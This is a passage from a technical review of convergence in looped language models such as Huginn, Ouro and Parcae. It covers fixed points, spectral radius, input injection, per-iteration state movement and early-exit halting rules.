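The layers within an iteration may change the state even when the complete iteration leaves it unchanged. Blayney and colleagues proved that when the loop is at a fixed point, each layer has its own fixed point, meaning that the state after that layer is the same in every iteration. One iteration of Huginn's four layers can be written as B4(B3(B2(B1(X)))). If this returns X, and Y = B1(X) is the state after layer 1, then running layers 2, 3 and 4 on Y gives X, and layer 1 turns X back into Y. A loop that began at layer 2 would therefore have Y as its fixed point, and the same argument applies to the other layers.

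The four points are usually different, so the state goes through the same closed cycle in every iteration. This cycle is unrelated to the orbits in Huginn's trajectory plots, which appear when the state is recorded once per iteration. A token at a fixed point still goes through the layer cycle, but it shows no orbit because its recorded state is the same at every iteration.

Their second proposition concerns attention. If X_t is the input to an attention step at iteration t, and S(X_t) is the resulting pattern of attention weights, then

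    ‖S(X_t) − S(X_{t−1})‖ ≤ (B κ / √d) ‖X_t − X_{t−1}‖

Here B is a bound on the size of the inputs, κ measures the size of the learned matrices that compare tokens, and d is the dimension of the attention head. As the states stop changing, the attention patterns must stop changing too. In a comparison across eight iterations, each layer's attention pattern most resembled the same layer's pattern in other iterations. This held even for Ouro, which does not reach a fixed point, so repeated attention patterns do not show that the states have settled.

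Once a loop has settled, each iteration performs the same operations on the same vectors and gets the same results. Any chain of steps that spans several iterations must be complete by then, and only a calculation that fits within one iteration can keep repeating.

### Equilibrium models and path independence

Researchers treated looped networks as searches for a fixed point before there were looped language models of Huginn's size. In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed that networks with the same weights in every layer, and with the input x entering at each layer, tended towards a fixed point as they got deeper, with each further layer contributing less than the one before. They therefore used a root-finding algorithm to solve f(z, x) = z for the state z directly, instead of applying the layer f repeatedly.

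Training differentiates this equation at the solution without storing the solver's intermediate steps, which reduced memory use by up to 88%. Bai and colleagues wrote that f generally has to be stable and constrained, and they chose designs in which normalisation or gates limit the outputs. They did not prove that every such network has a stable fixed point.

In an equilibrium model, the intermediate states depend on the solver, and a different solver can reach the same equilibrium through different states and produce the same output. The intermediate states could matter more in Huginn, because its training sends gradients through some of the iterations. But if Huginn has settled by the time the coda receives the state, the output depends only on that final state.

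Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, asked when such networks benefit from more iterations than they had in training. They concluded that networks benefit when they are path independent, meaning that they settle into the same final state from any starting state. The map x_{t+1} = x_t + 1 is not path independent, because its result depends on the starting value and the number of steps, while x_{t+1} = (x_t + 1)/2 converges to 1 from any starting value. To measure path independence in a network, they started it from final states it had reached on other inputs and computed the cosine similarity between the new final state and the usual one.

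On mazes larger than those in training, a path-independent network had a similarity score of 1.00 and an accuracy of 100%, while a path-dependent network had a similarity score of 0.32 and an accuracy of 87%. A search for bad starting states reduced the path-dependent network's accuracy to zero but did not reduce the path-independent network's accuracy.

They then tested whether path independence causes the better performance by retraining 12 networks on prefix sums, a task that involves computing the running parity of a string of bits. Starting half the examples from random noise increased both path independence and accuracy, as did randomly varying the number of iterations. Penalizing the networks for reaching the same end state from different starts reduced both. Huginn uses the same two interventions, a random starting state and a random r, and Geiping and colleagues cite this work as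 a basis for their design.

A network can be path independent without converging to a fixed point. Anil and colleagues describe a maze network that ended in different limit cycles under two solvers and still scored above 99.9% with both, though nothing in this result suggests that the cycling helped.

### Why the prompt has to keep entering

Both lines of work rely on input injection, and the linear map shows why. Without injection, b is zero and the prompt enters only as the starting state x_0, so the state after t steps is A^t x_0. If ρ(A) is below 1, the state shrinks to zero and the prompt disappears with it. With injection, b = Be for some matrix B, and the map settles at

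    x* = (I − A)⁻¹ B e

which depends on the prompt however long the loop runs.

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, extended the argument to nonlinear networks. He proved, under a mild assumption, that for almost all settings of the weights, the fixed points of a loop without injection are isolated. The prompt can then only select among fixed points that the weights have already determined. In principle, this could be enough for a task with a limited number of answers. But near an attracting fixed point, the effect of a small input change on the final state shrinks exponentially with the number of iterations, so training receives almost no signal about which point to select. With injection, the fixed point can move smoothly as the input changes.

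Labovich trained single-layer looped transformers on chess, sudoku and prefix sums. On the harder test problems, the best network with injection beat the best one without it for every task and type of normalisation. The theory concerns the limit of many iterations, so it applies less to Ouro, which normally runs four. Even a loop that multiplied everything by 0.9 per iteration would keep 66% of its starting state after four iterations.

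How the loop injects e also matters. Prairie and colleagues compare designs by their matrix A, the linear part of the update that carries over the old state. Ordinary residual layers add their output to the state, so the old state passes through unchanged. If the loop simply adds e as well, A is still the identity matrix, with a spectral radius of exactly 1. In Huginn and the retrofitted models, the adapter multiplies the state first, which makes a smaller radius possible but does not guarantee one. Much of the stability that researchers credit to injection may therefore come from the adapter.

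Blayney and colleagues showed that the usual random initialisation makes the radius small from the beginning. If the entries of a large D × D matrix are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, its spectral radius is close to σ√D. One common scheme, Xavier initialisation, gives an adapter a value of about 0.82. They also measured the radius after training:

| Model | Spectral radius of A |
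| --- | --- |
| Huginn-0125 | 0.24 |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.48 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 0.52 |

All four are well below 1, but Blayney and colleagues caution that the linear analysis does not strictly hold for Huginn, which normalises the state itself within every layer. Normalisation largely removes the overall scale, so the relevant quantity is how strongly the adapter weights the old state relative to the prompt. The figure of 0.24 does not mean that deviations shrink to a quarter at each iteration.

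Even where the analysis holds, A is only part of the Jacobian; the attention and feed-forward layers supply the rest. Buehlmaier measured the full Jacobian in small Parcae-style networks with random weights. With A fixed at 0.3 times the identity, the Jacobian's spectral radius averaged 0.84 at the fixed points he found. With A at 0.95 times the identity, it averaged 0.988. He also proved that an A of this kind with entries below 1 keeps the states bounded and guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that the loop will reach it.

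### Tests on untrained and trained networks

Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped models with random weights to separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. They tested the normalisation schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, each with and without injection, and averaged over five random seeds. Most schemes reached stable fixed points with injection, but none did without it.

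In one design without input injection, which used the normalisation scheme of the retrofitted models, the states grew without limit. Each new contribution therefore changed their direction less and less, so they seemed to converge when measured by cosine similarity.

Ouro's normalisation scheme was unstable even with injection, and Blayney and colleagues do not explain why. Among the trained models they studied, the three families with injection settle, while Ouro, which lacks it, drifts. But Ouro also uses a different normalisation scheme and was trained on only four iterations, so its drift cannot be attributed to the missing injection alone.

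Untrained networks with random weights can also circle. When Blayney and colleagues increased the depth to 16 layers, some of the injected models oscillated instead of settling. In Buehlmaier's networks, one or two of every ten initialisations were still moving on bounded paths after 20,000 iterations. At the largest width he tested, 256 dimensions, 29% failed to settle. An orbit by itself is therefore not evidence that a model is deliberating.

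*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* cites Kim (2026), who found that trained looped transformers with the same architecture, objective and task performance differed in how their hidden states moved, with some settling and others not. Huginn's orbits could still have a function, since they depend on the wording of the prompt, but showing that they do would require separate evidence.

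Blayney and colleagues ran the most direct test of the spectral radius by training five Parcae models with 140 million parameters each. In four of them, they replaced the matrix A with a single number ρ, fixed at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0 throughout training, so that every coordinate of the old state carried over at the same rate. The fifth model learned A in the usual way. Training used 8 iterations on average and at most 16, and the tests went up to 128.

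The model with ρ = 1.0 behaved much like the drifting example. Its states kept growing, and its perplexity rose once the loop ran longer than it had in training. With ρ = 0.25, both state size and perplexity stayed steady. Blayney and colleagues also tracked how widely each layer spread its attention. This profile stayed close to its form at iteration 16 in the ρ = 0.25 model but drifted away from it in the ρ = 1.0 model.

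Because the models differ in little besides ρ, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between Huginn and Ouro. But it covers only small models and next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues say it is still unclear whether stable behaviour helps or restricts a model on reasoning tasks.

A trained network can also have a stable fixed point that is useless for its task. Buehlmaier trained a tiny network with eight iterations to copy a symbol across six blank positions. Each position could attend only to itself and the one before it, so the symbol had to travel one position per iteration. Accuracy was 100% at eight iterations, 42% at ten and at chance from twelve onwards. Training made the fixed point more stable, lowering its spectral radius from 0.84 to about 0.72, but the output layer could not recover the symbol from it.

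Training with random iteration counts, as was done for Huginn, reduces this problem. When Buehlmaier drew a count from 7 to 16 for each batch, a network that learned the task could answer at any count in that range, though its accuracy still dropped at counts outside it.

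## How much each iteration moves the state in trained models

The theory leaves two things to measure in a trained model: how far a state is from where it ends up, and how far each iteration moves it. Blayney and colleagues measured both in four models, using 256 problems from the GSM8K test set with the reference solutions attached. They used the state at iteration 128 as the reference point, as in the original distance maps for Huginn, but measured the distance to it after every layer of every iteration.

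In Huginn, retrofitted Llama and the 770-million-parameter version of Parcae, the distance fell quickly and then stayed small. Ouro-1.4B kept drifting and never reached a fixed point, even though its individual steps also shrank to a low level. A state can keep drifting while its steps shrink. For example, if the steps all point the same way and have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, step 128 is less than 1% as long as the first. But the state still travels about 0.69 between steps 64 and 128, about as far as it did between steps 32 and 64, and it never converges.

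Shrinking steps are therefore weaker evidence of a fixed point than shrinking distances, and for some of the larger samples only steps were measured. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) ran Huginn for 32 iterations and four sizes of Parcae for 15, on 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The relative change per iteration fell in both the states and the attention patterns, more slowly in the largest Parcae (1.3 billion parameters) than in the smaller ones. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* followed 16,384 token positions in two models of the Huginn design. The step fell below 1% within 64 iterations for more than 97% of the tokens, though the paper warns that this does not establish contraction in general.

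### What counts as settled

In the broadest comparison, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) studied eight models. For each token, they divided the average length of the steps in the last third of the run by the average length in the first third, and counted the token as settled if the ratio was below 0.25. The ranges below cover three sets of 270 to 300 prompts: competition mathematics, simple arithmetic, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests.

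| Model | Loop | Iterations run | Tokens that settled | Shrinkage needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 6 | 10–19% | 0.71 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | carry | 6 | 40–62% | 0.71 |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 6 | 93–96% | 0.71 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | carry | 6 | 86–92% | 0.71 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 20 | 100% | 0.90 |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Huginn-0125 | re-read | 16 | 98–99% | 0.87 |
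| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | re-read | 16 | 100% | 0.87 |

The last column, calculated from the definition, gives the factor by which each step would have to shrink relative to the previous one for a token to just meet the threshold. The test is much stricter for Ouro than for Huginn because Ouro's steps have only four iterations to shrink, while Huginn's have ten. Ouro's six iterations produce five steps, and the test compares the fifth with the first. In Huginn's longer run, it compares steps 11 to 15 with steps 1 to 5.

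In Ouro-1.4B, the last step was about half as long as the first, a factor of 0.84 per iteration. If the steps kept shrinking at that rate for 16 iterations, the model would easily pass the test. So the gap between 10–19% and 98–100% partly reflects run length. Olszowiec and colleagues argue that the exact cut-off hardly matters because most models are far from it, but that doesn't address the difference in run length. Their test also cannot show that Ouro-2.6B has a fixed point, because a small fifth step is compatible with the kind of drift that Blayney and colleagues found in Ouro-1.4B over 128 iterations.

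It is unclear why the larger Ouro passes so much more often. Its developers built it by duplicating the 24 layers of the 1.4B model and training further, so one of its iterations is roughly equivalent to running the original stack twice. If the two halves had remained exact copies, the ratio of last to first step would fall from about 0.5 to about 0.25. The measured ratio is 0.15 or less, so the further training must have contributed too.

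The carry loop in LoopUS, a looped model made from the ordinary language model Qwen3-1.7B, settles on every token. But LoopUS has a gate that smooths the updates, which is partly why its late steps are small.

### Rapid or slow convergence

*FlyingStart* (2026) reports that each iteration multiplies Huginn's distance to its final state by a nearly constant 0.74 to 0.75. At 0.75, 10% of the initial distance is left after 8 iterations and 1% after 16. This rate is consistent with both Blayney and colleagues, who write that Huginn converges rapidly, and Olszowiec and colleagues, who write that its state "settles slowly". On a plot of 128 iterations, nearly all the movement toward the final state appears in the first 16. Olszowiec and colleagues stopped at 16, half of Huginn's average in training, so that movement took up their whole plot.

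Huginn's most likely next token changed an average of 1.4 to 1.7 times per token during the loop, while no other model averaged more than 0.82 changes on any of the three prompt sets. Covering 99% of the distance in 16 iterations is fast compared with Ouro, but slow compared with models whose most likely next token is usually settled after one or two iterations.

*FlyingStart* also found that the final state did not depend on the random starting state, as the original Huginn plots had suggested for a few tokens.

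However, the steps don't shrink at a constant rate over the whole run. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) measured each of Huginn's steps as a fraction of the state's length. They described the decline, from 0.92 to 0.019 over 32 iterations, as exponential, but they also report values below 0.03 after iteration 16, which is too low for a single exponential with those endpoints. Together, the figures imply that the steps shrink by about a fifth per iteration in the first half and by only a few percent per iteration in the second.

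Longer runs show a similar tail. In a Huginn-style model with two looped layers, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* measured how much the keys and values, the vectors that attention reads, changed over a span of five iterations. The change was 1.23% at iteration 25 and 0.59% at iteration 160. The remaining change could come from a few tokens that settle slowly, from directions that settle slowly within every token, or from numerical error, because bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for running such models, stores each number only to within about 0.4%.

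### How Huginn responds to noise, and why it can still have orbits

Dau and colleagues tested for contraction by adding random noise to a state partway through the computation and measuring how the resulting difference grew or shrank. The noise was 10% as long as the state. They compared Huginn with two ordinary transformers and with Sona, their own 543-million-parameter mathematics model, which has two looped blocks and runs each four times. Their table lists six configurations because it includes three versions of Sona, although they refer to five in the text.

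| Model | Noise ratio per iteration or layer | Participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn-0125 | 0.892 | 95% |
| Sona | 1.067 | 78% |
| Sona, 1,000 more training steps at fixed depth | 1.069 | 76% |
| Sona, 1,000 more training steps at random depth | 1.053 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (ordinary) | 1.011 | 90% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (ordinary) | 1.060 | 90% |

A noise ratio below 1 means that a disturbance fades, which happened only in Huginn. Training with random iteration counts could explain this, although the ratio barely changed when Dau and colleagues trained Sona that way for 1,000 steps. The training was short and Sona had already learned to run at one depth, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of using random counts from the start. Dau and colleagues leave the cause open and mention model size, training data and the design of the recurrent block as possibilities. Blayney and colleagues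 found that untrained networks settled only with input injection, which points to the design.

The ratios are more reliable as a comparison than as exact rates. A factor of 1.060 over Qwen3's 28 layers would amplify noise about fivefold, but the text of the paper gives more than eightyfold. Huginn's ratio of 0.892, at which noise takes 40 iterations to fall to 1%, is not directly comparable with the faster 0.75 in *FlyingStart*. The Huginn figure measures how quickly random noise fades, while the *FlyingStart* figure measures how quickly the state converges from its usual starting point. The noise ratio would be expected to be higher if it averages over the slow second half of the run as well as the fast first half.

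Dau and colleagues conclude that Huginn "learned a contraction mapping". A strict contraction cannot have orbits, and Huginn does, but their measurement is compatible with orbits. When a state circles on a stable orbit, disturbances that push it off the orbit fade, while those that push it forward along the orbit persist. Random noise spread over 5,280 dimensions has only about 2% of its length in any one plane, so very little of it pushes the state along the orbit. If this 2% never faded and the rest shrank by a factor of 0.892 per iteration, the rest would need about 34 iterations to become equally small, so a run of 32 would show almost nothing but fading.

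Large orbits are also too rare to shift an average over 40 to 60 documents. Huginn evidently damps most disturbances on most tokens, but the states of a few tokens could still orbit.

### The direction of the steps

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) measured the length of each step and the cosine of the angle between it and the previous step. Step length fell sharply within 5 to 10 iterations. The cosine rose from low, noisy values to a plateau, which was around 0.5 to 0.65 in later training checkpoints. These values correspond to angles of roughly 50 to 60 degrees, although the paper describes the steps as increasingly orthogonal, which would mean a cosine approaching 0.

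Pappone and colleagues describe the state as changing at two scales, with small refinements within each loop and larger moves from one loop to the next. They trained a 12-layer model of GPT-2 size on 300 million tokens, with three separate loops: layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Each loop has its own weights and receives fresh noise when it begins. The larger moves have no direct counterpart in Huginn, which has only one loop. Its closest equivalent is the cycle through the four layers within each iteration.

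Steps can shrink and turn even in a system that refines no meaning. Buehlmaier iterated a random 8 × 8 matrix followed by a squashing function, with no attention, training or language. The steps shrank, apart from a small rebound around the eighth, and their direction turned until the cosine with the first step reached −0.63, then swung back. When he strengthened the matrix, the steps stopped shrinking and the state circulated on a bounded orbit. The complex eigenvalues of a stable map produce shrinking, turning steps whatever the map computes.

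Huginn's steps also seem to change direction. If the state approached its limit in a straight line at the rate in *FlyingStart*, the remaining distance would always be 2.9 times the length of the latest step. If each step instead turned 90 degrees from the last, the ratio would be 0.6. The measured ratio was 0.95 when a stopping rule ended the loop, so successive steps must partly cancel.

The participation ratio that Dau and colleagues report measures how many directions the steps of a whole run take. They scaled every step to length 1, stacked the steps into a matrix and computed (Σσ)² / Σσ² from its singular values σ. Steps along one line give 1, and n steps at right angles to each other give n, so Huginn's 95% corresponds to about 30 directions out of 32. A quarter-turn spiral in a plane would give only 2, which rules out the simplest picture of Huginn's path, a flat spiral into a point.

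Dau and colleagues take a high ratio to mean that the iterations perform different transformations, but a run of random steps in 5,280 dimensions would also score close to 100%. The measure gives the tiny steps at the end of the run, where rounding matters most, the same weight as the large ones at the start. A run can also score high when its steps point in similar directions. If each step had a cosine of 0.6 with the one before, 0.36 with the one before that, and so on, a long run would still score about 80%.

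### Keys settle before values

In attention, each token has a key, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. A looped model computes new keys and values at every iteration. *Looped Latent Attention* (O'Neill and Reid, 2026) tracked both through Ouro's four iterations and Huginn's 32, and found that values took longer than keys to converge in both models. In Ouro-1.4B, differences between iterations account for 6% of the variance in keys and 17% in values.

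Attention patterns thus seem to settle before the values do. This helps explain why Ouro's attention patterns are so similar from one iteration to the next even though its states drift. The late changes in values can still affect the output. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly small errors in the stored keys and values would change each model's predictions, and attributed 58% of the effect in Huginn and 94% in Ouro to the values.

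O'Neill and Reid also replaced the keys and values of all four Ouro iterations with those from the last one. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79% to zero. When they instead compressed the whole sequence of keys and values into the same amount of memory, accuracy was 80%. Ouro's early iterations evidently need their own keys and values, but this does not show that those keys and values contain intermediate results. An early iteration might fail just because it has never received keys and values in their final form.

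Compressing the keys and values of all 32 iterations in Huginn into the space that one iteration normally takes up left the most likely next token unchanged 95% of the time. Such compression would be easy if the hidden state soon came close to its endpoint.

### Room for a chain of steps

A chain of steps needs a record of its progress, and the position of Huginn's state can supply one while the state is still approaching its limit. The chain must be complete by the time the state settles, so on most tokens it would have to fit into roughly the first 16 iterations. Such a chain is harder to learn because gradients reach only the last eight iterations of a training run. In a 32-iteration run, the finished model's state hardly moves during those eight iterations, so Huginn would have had to learn the chain mainly from shorter runs.

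Because Ouro's state keeps drifting, it indicates how far the loop has progressed at every iteration. Olszowiec and colleagues used eight statistics to describe where each attention head in the last looped layer attends, and tracked them across iterations. The heads kept their roles in every model. After the researchers subtracted the change common to all heads, the remaining changes in Ouro's heads were nearly the same on every prompt, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, compared with 0.29 to 0.69 in the re-read loops. Ouro thus behaves more like a short stack of slightly different layers, while Huginn behaves more like a procedure that runs until its state stops changing.

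Ouro and Huginn differ in so many design choices that it is hard to say which one explains the difference in convergence. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) converts Ouro's design into Huginn's one change at a time and finds that adding a prelude and a coda gives the clearest gains in benchmark scores. Measuring convergence after each change would show which of them makes the loop settle.

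The size of an iteration's step is a poor measure of how much useful work it does. Sona's steps stay large, at 26% to 52% of the state's length, and point in varied directions. Yet when Dau and colleagues kept the number of block applications at eight, running four distinct iterations instead of repeating the first improved the next-token loss by less than 0.01. By comparison, the total gap in loss between one application and eight was about 1.5. Conversely, a small step can change the output if the two most likely tokens are almost tied.

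The steady decline in how far each iteration moves Huginn's state looks more like refinement than a series of separate operations, which might produce bursts of movement. But most of the published curves are averages over many tokens. If each token's state made one sudden jump, at an iteration that varied from token to token, the average could still fall smoothly.

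## Whether some tokens and problems take more iterations

Tokens take different numbers of iterations to settle, and Geiping and colleagues interpreted slow settling in their distance maps as deliberation. Later studies mostly looked at the output instead, recording the iteration at which the prediction for a token stopped changing and checking whether this happened later on harder problems.

### Stopping when the prediction settles

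Geiping and colleagues designed a rule that ends Huginn's loop separately for each generated token and needs no extra training. After every iteration, the coda turns the state into next-token probabilities p_i. The rule compares these with the probabilities one iteration earlier, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

    KL(p_i ‖ p_{i-1}) = Σ_v p_i(v) ln( p_i(v) / p_{i-1}(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The loop stops when the divergence falls below 0.0005.

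Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are possible, and that the probability of "yes" goes from 60% to 62% and then to 63% over three iterations. The first change gives

    0.62 ln(0.62/0.60) + 0.38 ln(0.38/0.40) ≈ 0.0008

which is above the threshold, so the loop continues. The second change gives about 0.0002, and the loop stops.

The rule compares only neighbouring iterations, so it can miss a slow change. If "yes" starts at 53% and loses one percentage point per iteration, the first change is small enough to stop the loop at 52%, but three more iterations would have put "no" ahead.

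A token that stops early also lacks keys and values for the iterations it skips, but later tokens may run those iterations and attend to it at each one. Geiping and colleagues fill these gaps with the keys and values from the stopped token's last iteration. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat replies, Huginn scored 5.56 with early exits and 5.66 with 32 iterations for every token. The standard errors were about 0.39, so this test could not have detected a moderate loss of quality.

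In a comparison across subjects, Huginn answered the first 50 questions from several categories of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, as free-form chat. It stopped earlier on high-school mathematics than on logical fallacies or moral scenarios, with moral scenarios taking 3.5 more iterations on average than mathematics. This fits poorly with the idea that iterations are reasoning steps, since one would expect mathematics to need the most steps. But the model wrote its replies out, so it could have spread the steps of a calculation over many tokens, each of which needed few iterations.

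In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues started the loop for each new token from the previous token's final state instead of random noise. This saved one to two iterations on average, which they describe as reusing earlier computation. A simpler explanation is that the previous token's state is closer to the new endpoint than noise is. If the distance to the endpoint shrinks by 25% with each iteration, the rate *FlyingStart* reports, a start that is 25% closer saves one iteration and a start that is 44% closer saves two. Starting from the final state of a token in an unrelated text would help separate the two explanations, because that state contains no useful computation about the current text.

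### When the top prediction becomes final

Olszowiec and colleagues measured the decision iteration, the first iteration after which a token's top prediction no longer changes. The ranges below cover GSM8K and the three prompt sets they had used to test whether states settle. The last column shows how much of the total KL divergence between successive iterations came after the decision.

| Model | Layers run by the end of iteration 1 | Answer tokens decided at iteration 1 | Iteration by which 90% are decided | Change after the decision |
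| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 70–85% | 2–5 | 77% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 83–92% | 1–2 | 82% |
| Parcae-1.3B | 24 | 85–90% | 2–3 | 86% |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 14 | 83–93% | 1–2 | 88% |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 28 | 29–36% | 2 | 35% |
| Huginn-0125 | 8 | 28–42% | 8–11 | 46% |

On average over the four sets, Ouro (including its reasoning-tuned versions), Parcae and retrofitted OLMo-2 decided 76% to 89% of their answer tokens at the first iteration. Later iterations mostly changed the probabilities without changing the chosen token, and the gap between the top two tokens kept growing. This looks like refinement, though Ouro is trained to predict well after every iteration, which encourages early decisions.

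Huginn decided only 33% of tokens at the first iteration. Part of the difference is that Huginn has run only 8 layers by then, while Ouro-2.6B has run 48. But the number of layers doesn't explain all of it, because retrofitted OLMo-2 decides most tokens within 14 layers, whereas Huginn takes 36 to 48 to decide 90%. Retrofitted OLMo-2's layers come from a model that had to predict the next token in a single pass, which probably helps.

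A decision may come late because the top prediction alternated between two words that fit equally well, rather than because the model was working through a problem. The decision iteration also depends on where the run ends. Huginn's runs ended at the 16th iteration, so these figures don't include any later changes.

In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) tracked Huginn's answers to 128 MMLU questions and 128 ARC challenge questions over 32 iterations, comparing only the probabilities of the four answer labels. The preferred label changed between iterations 16 and 32 on 16% of the MMLU questions and 23% of the ARC questions. Each answer is a single token on a difficult multiple-choice question, so the share of predictions that change this late is likely to be lower for ordinary text.

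### Harder problems

If a loop adapted to difficulty, harder problems should produce later decisions or more changes of the top prediction. Olszowiec and colleagues compared five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of changes per token varied by less than 0.08 from the easiest level to the hardest in every model, and the share of tokens that settled varied by less than three percentage points.

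The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic. As the numbers in the question grew from one digit to three, its top prediction changed more often, from about 1.3 times per token to 1.7. The increase could reflect extra steps of calculation. It could also reflect guessing, since the questions included multiplication and a model with no reliable answer for a product may switch between digits.

The flat result on MATH is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models wrote out their solutions. A level-5 problem may need a longer solution or a cleverer idea, but most tokens in that solution are ordinary words and symbols. Averaging over all tokens could hide a few that took more iterations. Arithmetic questions have short answers, so averaging dilutes the effect less.

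In a more controlled test, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026, *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*) trained small looped transformers, with four layers and up to six iterations, to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23. The expressions had up to ten operations, no input token revealed their length, and the network had to give only the final answer. With suitable training, the output stayed uncertain and the hidden state kept changing for more iterations when expressions had more operations.

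Looped networks can therefore come to take more iterations on harder problems when they must do the whole calculation before producing a single answer token. This does not show that each iteration performs one operation. The best of these networks reached 99% accuracy on expressions with up to ten operations using an average of about 1.5 iterations, or six layers, under a rule that stopped each example once the network was confident. Longer expressions could take more iterations under either account of the loop.

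### Exit rules based on the movement of the state

Instead of decoding a prediction after every iteration, a rule can look at the latent state itself, which is cheaper because it avoids computing a score for every token in the vocabulary. The obvious version stops when the latest step, Δ_k = s_{k+1} − s_k, is shorter than some threshold τ. Pappone and colleagues proposed using the difference between successive steps, which they call acceleration:

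    a_k = ‖Δ_k − Δ_{k-1}‖

The loop stops when a_k is below τ twice in a row. This rule was designed for spirals, in which the steps may be short while their direction keeps changing.

In the GPT-2-sized model, raising τ from 10^-5 to 10^-2 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with almost no loss in prediction quality. The KL rule also preserved quality but ran more slowly. The step-length rule was fast, but quality got worse above τ = 10^-3 and fell sharply at 10^-2.

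It is less clear that the advantage comes from acceleration itself. If two steps have equal length and the angle between them is 60 degrees, their difference is exactly as long as each step. The average angles in the paper's model were close to 60 degrees, so the acceleration and step-length rules should often cross the same threshold at about the same time. Requiring two small values in a row delays the exit by an iteration, and the paper describes that check only for the acceleration rule. Applying it to the step-length rule too would make the comparison fairer.

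The two rules differ more on drifting states. A slider, which moves by the same vector at every iteration, has zero acceleration, so the acceleration rule stops it however fast it is moving. On a steady orbit, the size of the acceleration stays constant, and the rule may never stop the loop. In both cases, the rule ignores whether the movement affects the prediction.

### Learned halting gates

Other models, such as Ouro, learn when to stop. After each iteration, their exit gate computes a probability e_t of stopping now, given that the loop has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at iteration t is then

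    q_t = e_t (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) ... (1 − e_{t-1})

with any remaining probability assigned to the last iteration. The usual rule stops when the running total of q_t reaches a threshold. If a gate gave some inputs many more iterations, one might conclude that those inputs needed them.

That conclusion does not follow, because q_t also weights the prediction errors in training, as in Ouro's loss, so the gate changes the trajectory it later selects an exit from. Popescu and colleagues separated the two roles by replacing q_t in the loss with fixed weights, the same for every input. After training, they chose exits with simple measures such as the gap between the top two scores.

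On the arithmetic task, the network with fixed weights that favoured early iterations needed an average of 1.4 iterations to reach 95% accuracy. Networks trained jointly with a gate needed 2.8 iterations when the gate was linear and 3.6 when it was larger, and neither reached 98% accuracy. The learned gates did assign later exits to longer, more difficult expressions, but the states at those exits often gave wrong answers.

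Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained networks and fitted new gates to their states. The new gates worked well on the network trained with fixed weights but brought no improvement on one trained jointly with a gate. The gates could therefore choose good exits, and the weakness was mainly in the trajectories that joint training had produced.

They could not retrain Ouro in this way, so they compared its released gate with the best simple rule on six benchmarks at each of Ouro's two sizes. The simple rule was more accurate in 5 of the 12 comparisons, used fewer iterations in 7, and did both in 3. Many differences were small. Olszowiec and colleagues found that, in runs of six iterations, Ouro's gate signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the top prediction had stopped changing. They counted the signal from the point where e_t stayed above 50%, whereas Ouro uses a cumulative rule.

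The rule for choosing thresholds can even determine which halting method saves more iterations. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, compared the Ouro-1.4B gate with a trained probe that estimates whether the answer will change again. On 8,517 multiple-choice questions, the probe saved 5.3 percentage points more of the four-iteration budget than the gate under a strict rule, but 2.2 points less under a looser one. The probe had no demonstrated advantage over the KL divergence between successive answer distributions, which needs no training. So far, learned signals seem to add little beyond checking whether the prediction has stopped changing.

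The reported number of iterations can be lower than the number tokens actually run. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) describe a gate that puts 33% of its probability on the first of eight iterations and 18% on the last. Its average is 3.7 iterations, but a rule that stops once the total probability reaches 90% runs all eight. They found the same gap in gates they trained on weighted mixtures of the states from all iterations. In a model with 370 million parameters, the gate's predicted average was 3.74 iterations, while tokens actually ran 7.76.

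The mixture was the cause, because training never scored the single state at which a token would stop. Scoring every iteration reduced the number of iterations only when combined with a strong penalty that favoured early exits, so the count partly reflects the penalty. Pagadala points out that Ouro's released code runs all the iterations before selecting which state to decode.

### Other reasons for slow convergence

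Uncertainty about the next token can delay an exit under the KL rule even if the state moves exactly as it does elsewhere. Suppose again that only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and that one iteration changes the difference between their scores (before the conversion to probabilities) by a small amount z. Then

    KL ≈ p (1 − p) z² / 2

For the same z, the divergence is 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. If z shrinks to 0.75 of its value at each iteration, as the distance in *FlyingStart* does, the divergence shrinks to 0.56 of its value and takes between five and six iterations to fall by a factor of 25. The 3.5-iteration difference between mathematics and moral scenarios corresponds to the difference between an even split and about 97% confidence.

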